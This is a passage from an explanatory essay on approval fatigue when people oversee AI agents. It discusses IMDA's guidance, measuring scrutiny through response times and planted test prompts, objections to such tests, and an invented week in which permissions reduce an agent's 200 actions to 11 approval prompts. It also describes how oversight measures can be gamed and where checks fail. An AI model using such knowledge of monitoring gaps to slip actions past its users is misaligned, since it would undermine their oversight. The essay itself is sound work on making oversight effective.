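None of the positions gives a strong reason to reject a limit outright. They differ mainly on how much the remaining prompts protect people, which a maker could measure.

### Measuring whether users still check

IMDA's framework offers some of the most specific official advice on approval fatigue, which it calls "alert fatigue". Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for approving or refusing. It should train the people who approve, check that they know enough to judge the agent's work, and support them with automated monitoring. It should also audit their oversight regularly. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes the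 framework as a set of guidelines, so organisations are not legally required to follow it. IMDA wrote it for organisations, so someone using an agent at home would depend on the agent's maker to follow it.

For the audit, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate or a short response time may mean people are approving requests without reading them, but either could also mean the agent is good and its requests are simple.

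Response time is more useful when compared with the risk of each decision. A user who spends three seconds on a lunch invitation and 25 on a contract is probably adjusting their attention to the stakes, while one who spends three seconds on both probably isn't. Comparing each user's times only with their own also avoids penalising people who read quickly. Response time still can't show that the user understood the contract or was looking at the screen.

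Planted errors measure scrutiny more directly. The maker occasionally shows a card for an action that the user plainly didn't request, such as sending a tax return to a stranger, and records whether she refuses. If she presses "Allow", the agent doesn't carry out the action and tells her it was a test. Anthropic used the same idea in its test with paid testers.

Airport security has used this method for years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. This measures how many threats screeners catch and gives them practice with objects that rarely appear. In laboratory research by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed fewer rare targets after short periods of searching with frequent targets and full feedback. But those people were searching pictures, and a planted approval card might not have the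 same effect. One test among 50 ordinary cards would also be rare, unlike the targets in those practice periods.

One of three serious objections to planting errors is surveillance. IMDA suggests identifying "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from everyone else's, and an employer could use such scores to punish people. A maker can avoid much of this by measuring the product instead of the person. If a user is tested once a month and catches six of twelve planted errors in a year, her true catch rate is somewhere between about 25% and 75%, which is too wide a range to judge her by. Testing 1,000 users once each would give the product's catch rate to within about three percentage points, so the maker could delete the individual results.

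Planted errors are also deceptive. Users should agree to them in advance, and the agent should reveal each test immediately afterwards. It should never use tests that could frighten someone, such as a fake message from a hospital. Even with these limits, a user might see a real danger, assume it's another test and press "Allow" to find out. Keeping tests rare reduces that risk, and the maker could tell users to refuse anything suspicious, even if it might be a test.

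The last objection is that people will game the measure. A maker could plant absurd errors that anyone would catch and advertise the result. Users could learn what the tests look like, or refuse everything unusual. An outside evaluator could write the tests and publish both the catch rate and the share of legitimate requests that users refused. This would largely meet Green's demand for evidence that human oversight works.

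### A week with 200 actions

Suppose the woman's agent takes 200 actions in a week (all numbers in this example are invented). She has given it 90-day permissions to reply within existing conversations, manage meetings and reorder household goods, with a separate spending limit of $100 a week.

| Action | Number | Cost of a mistake | Can she undo it? | What the agent does | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
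| Read and search email, calendar and shops | 90 | Low | Nothing to undo | Goes ahead | 0 |
| Label and archive messages | 40 | Low | Yes | Goes ahead and lists them in a summary | 0 |
| Save draft replies | 20 | Low | Yes | Goes ahead | 0 |
| Reply to people already in a conversation | 24 | Usually low | For ten minutes | Holds each reply, then sends it | 0 |
| Write to someone new or attach a file | 6 | Possibly high | No | Asks | 6 |
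| Delete messages | 5 | Possibly high | For 30 days | Moves them to the bin | 0 |
| Accept or move meetings | 4 | Low | Usually | Goes ahead and lists them in a summary | 0 |
| Reorder household goods | 6 | Up to $15 each | Usually | Buys within the weekly limit | 0 |
| Buy something new | 3 | Medium or high | Sometimes | Asks | 3 |
| Make non-refundable bookings | 2 | High | No | Asks | 2 |
| Total | 200 | | | | 11 |

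She would get 110 prompts if the agent asked about everything except reading and searching, and the limits reduce that to 11. Renewing her three permissions and answering one planted test a month would add about one card every two weeks. At five seconds each, the 110 prompts would take her about nine minutes, while she could spend 30 seconds on each of the 11 or 12 cards and finish in six minutes.

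The leaving present would trigger two of those cards, one for the gift and one for the email about everybody's share. With fewer than two cards a day, she has a much better chance of noticing that the email is also going to the colleague who is leaving. A reply to the wrong Sam would also trigger a card, unless he was already in the conversation.

The 189 actions that run without a prompt can still go wrong. If one in 200 of the routine replies contained a serious mistake, she would send a reply with one about every eight weeks unless she caught it during the ten-minute delay. The software could also sort actions incorrectly. If it missed risky actions at the rate Yan's missed tools, one or two of the 11 risky actions would go ahead each week without a card.

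The number of prompts also depends on her work. If half of her 30 emails went to new people or carried attachments, she would get 20 prompts instead of 11. And keeping that number low might only slow the decline in her attention, as Vance's phone experiment suggests.
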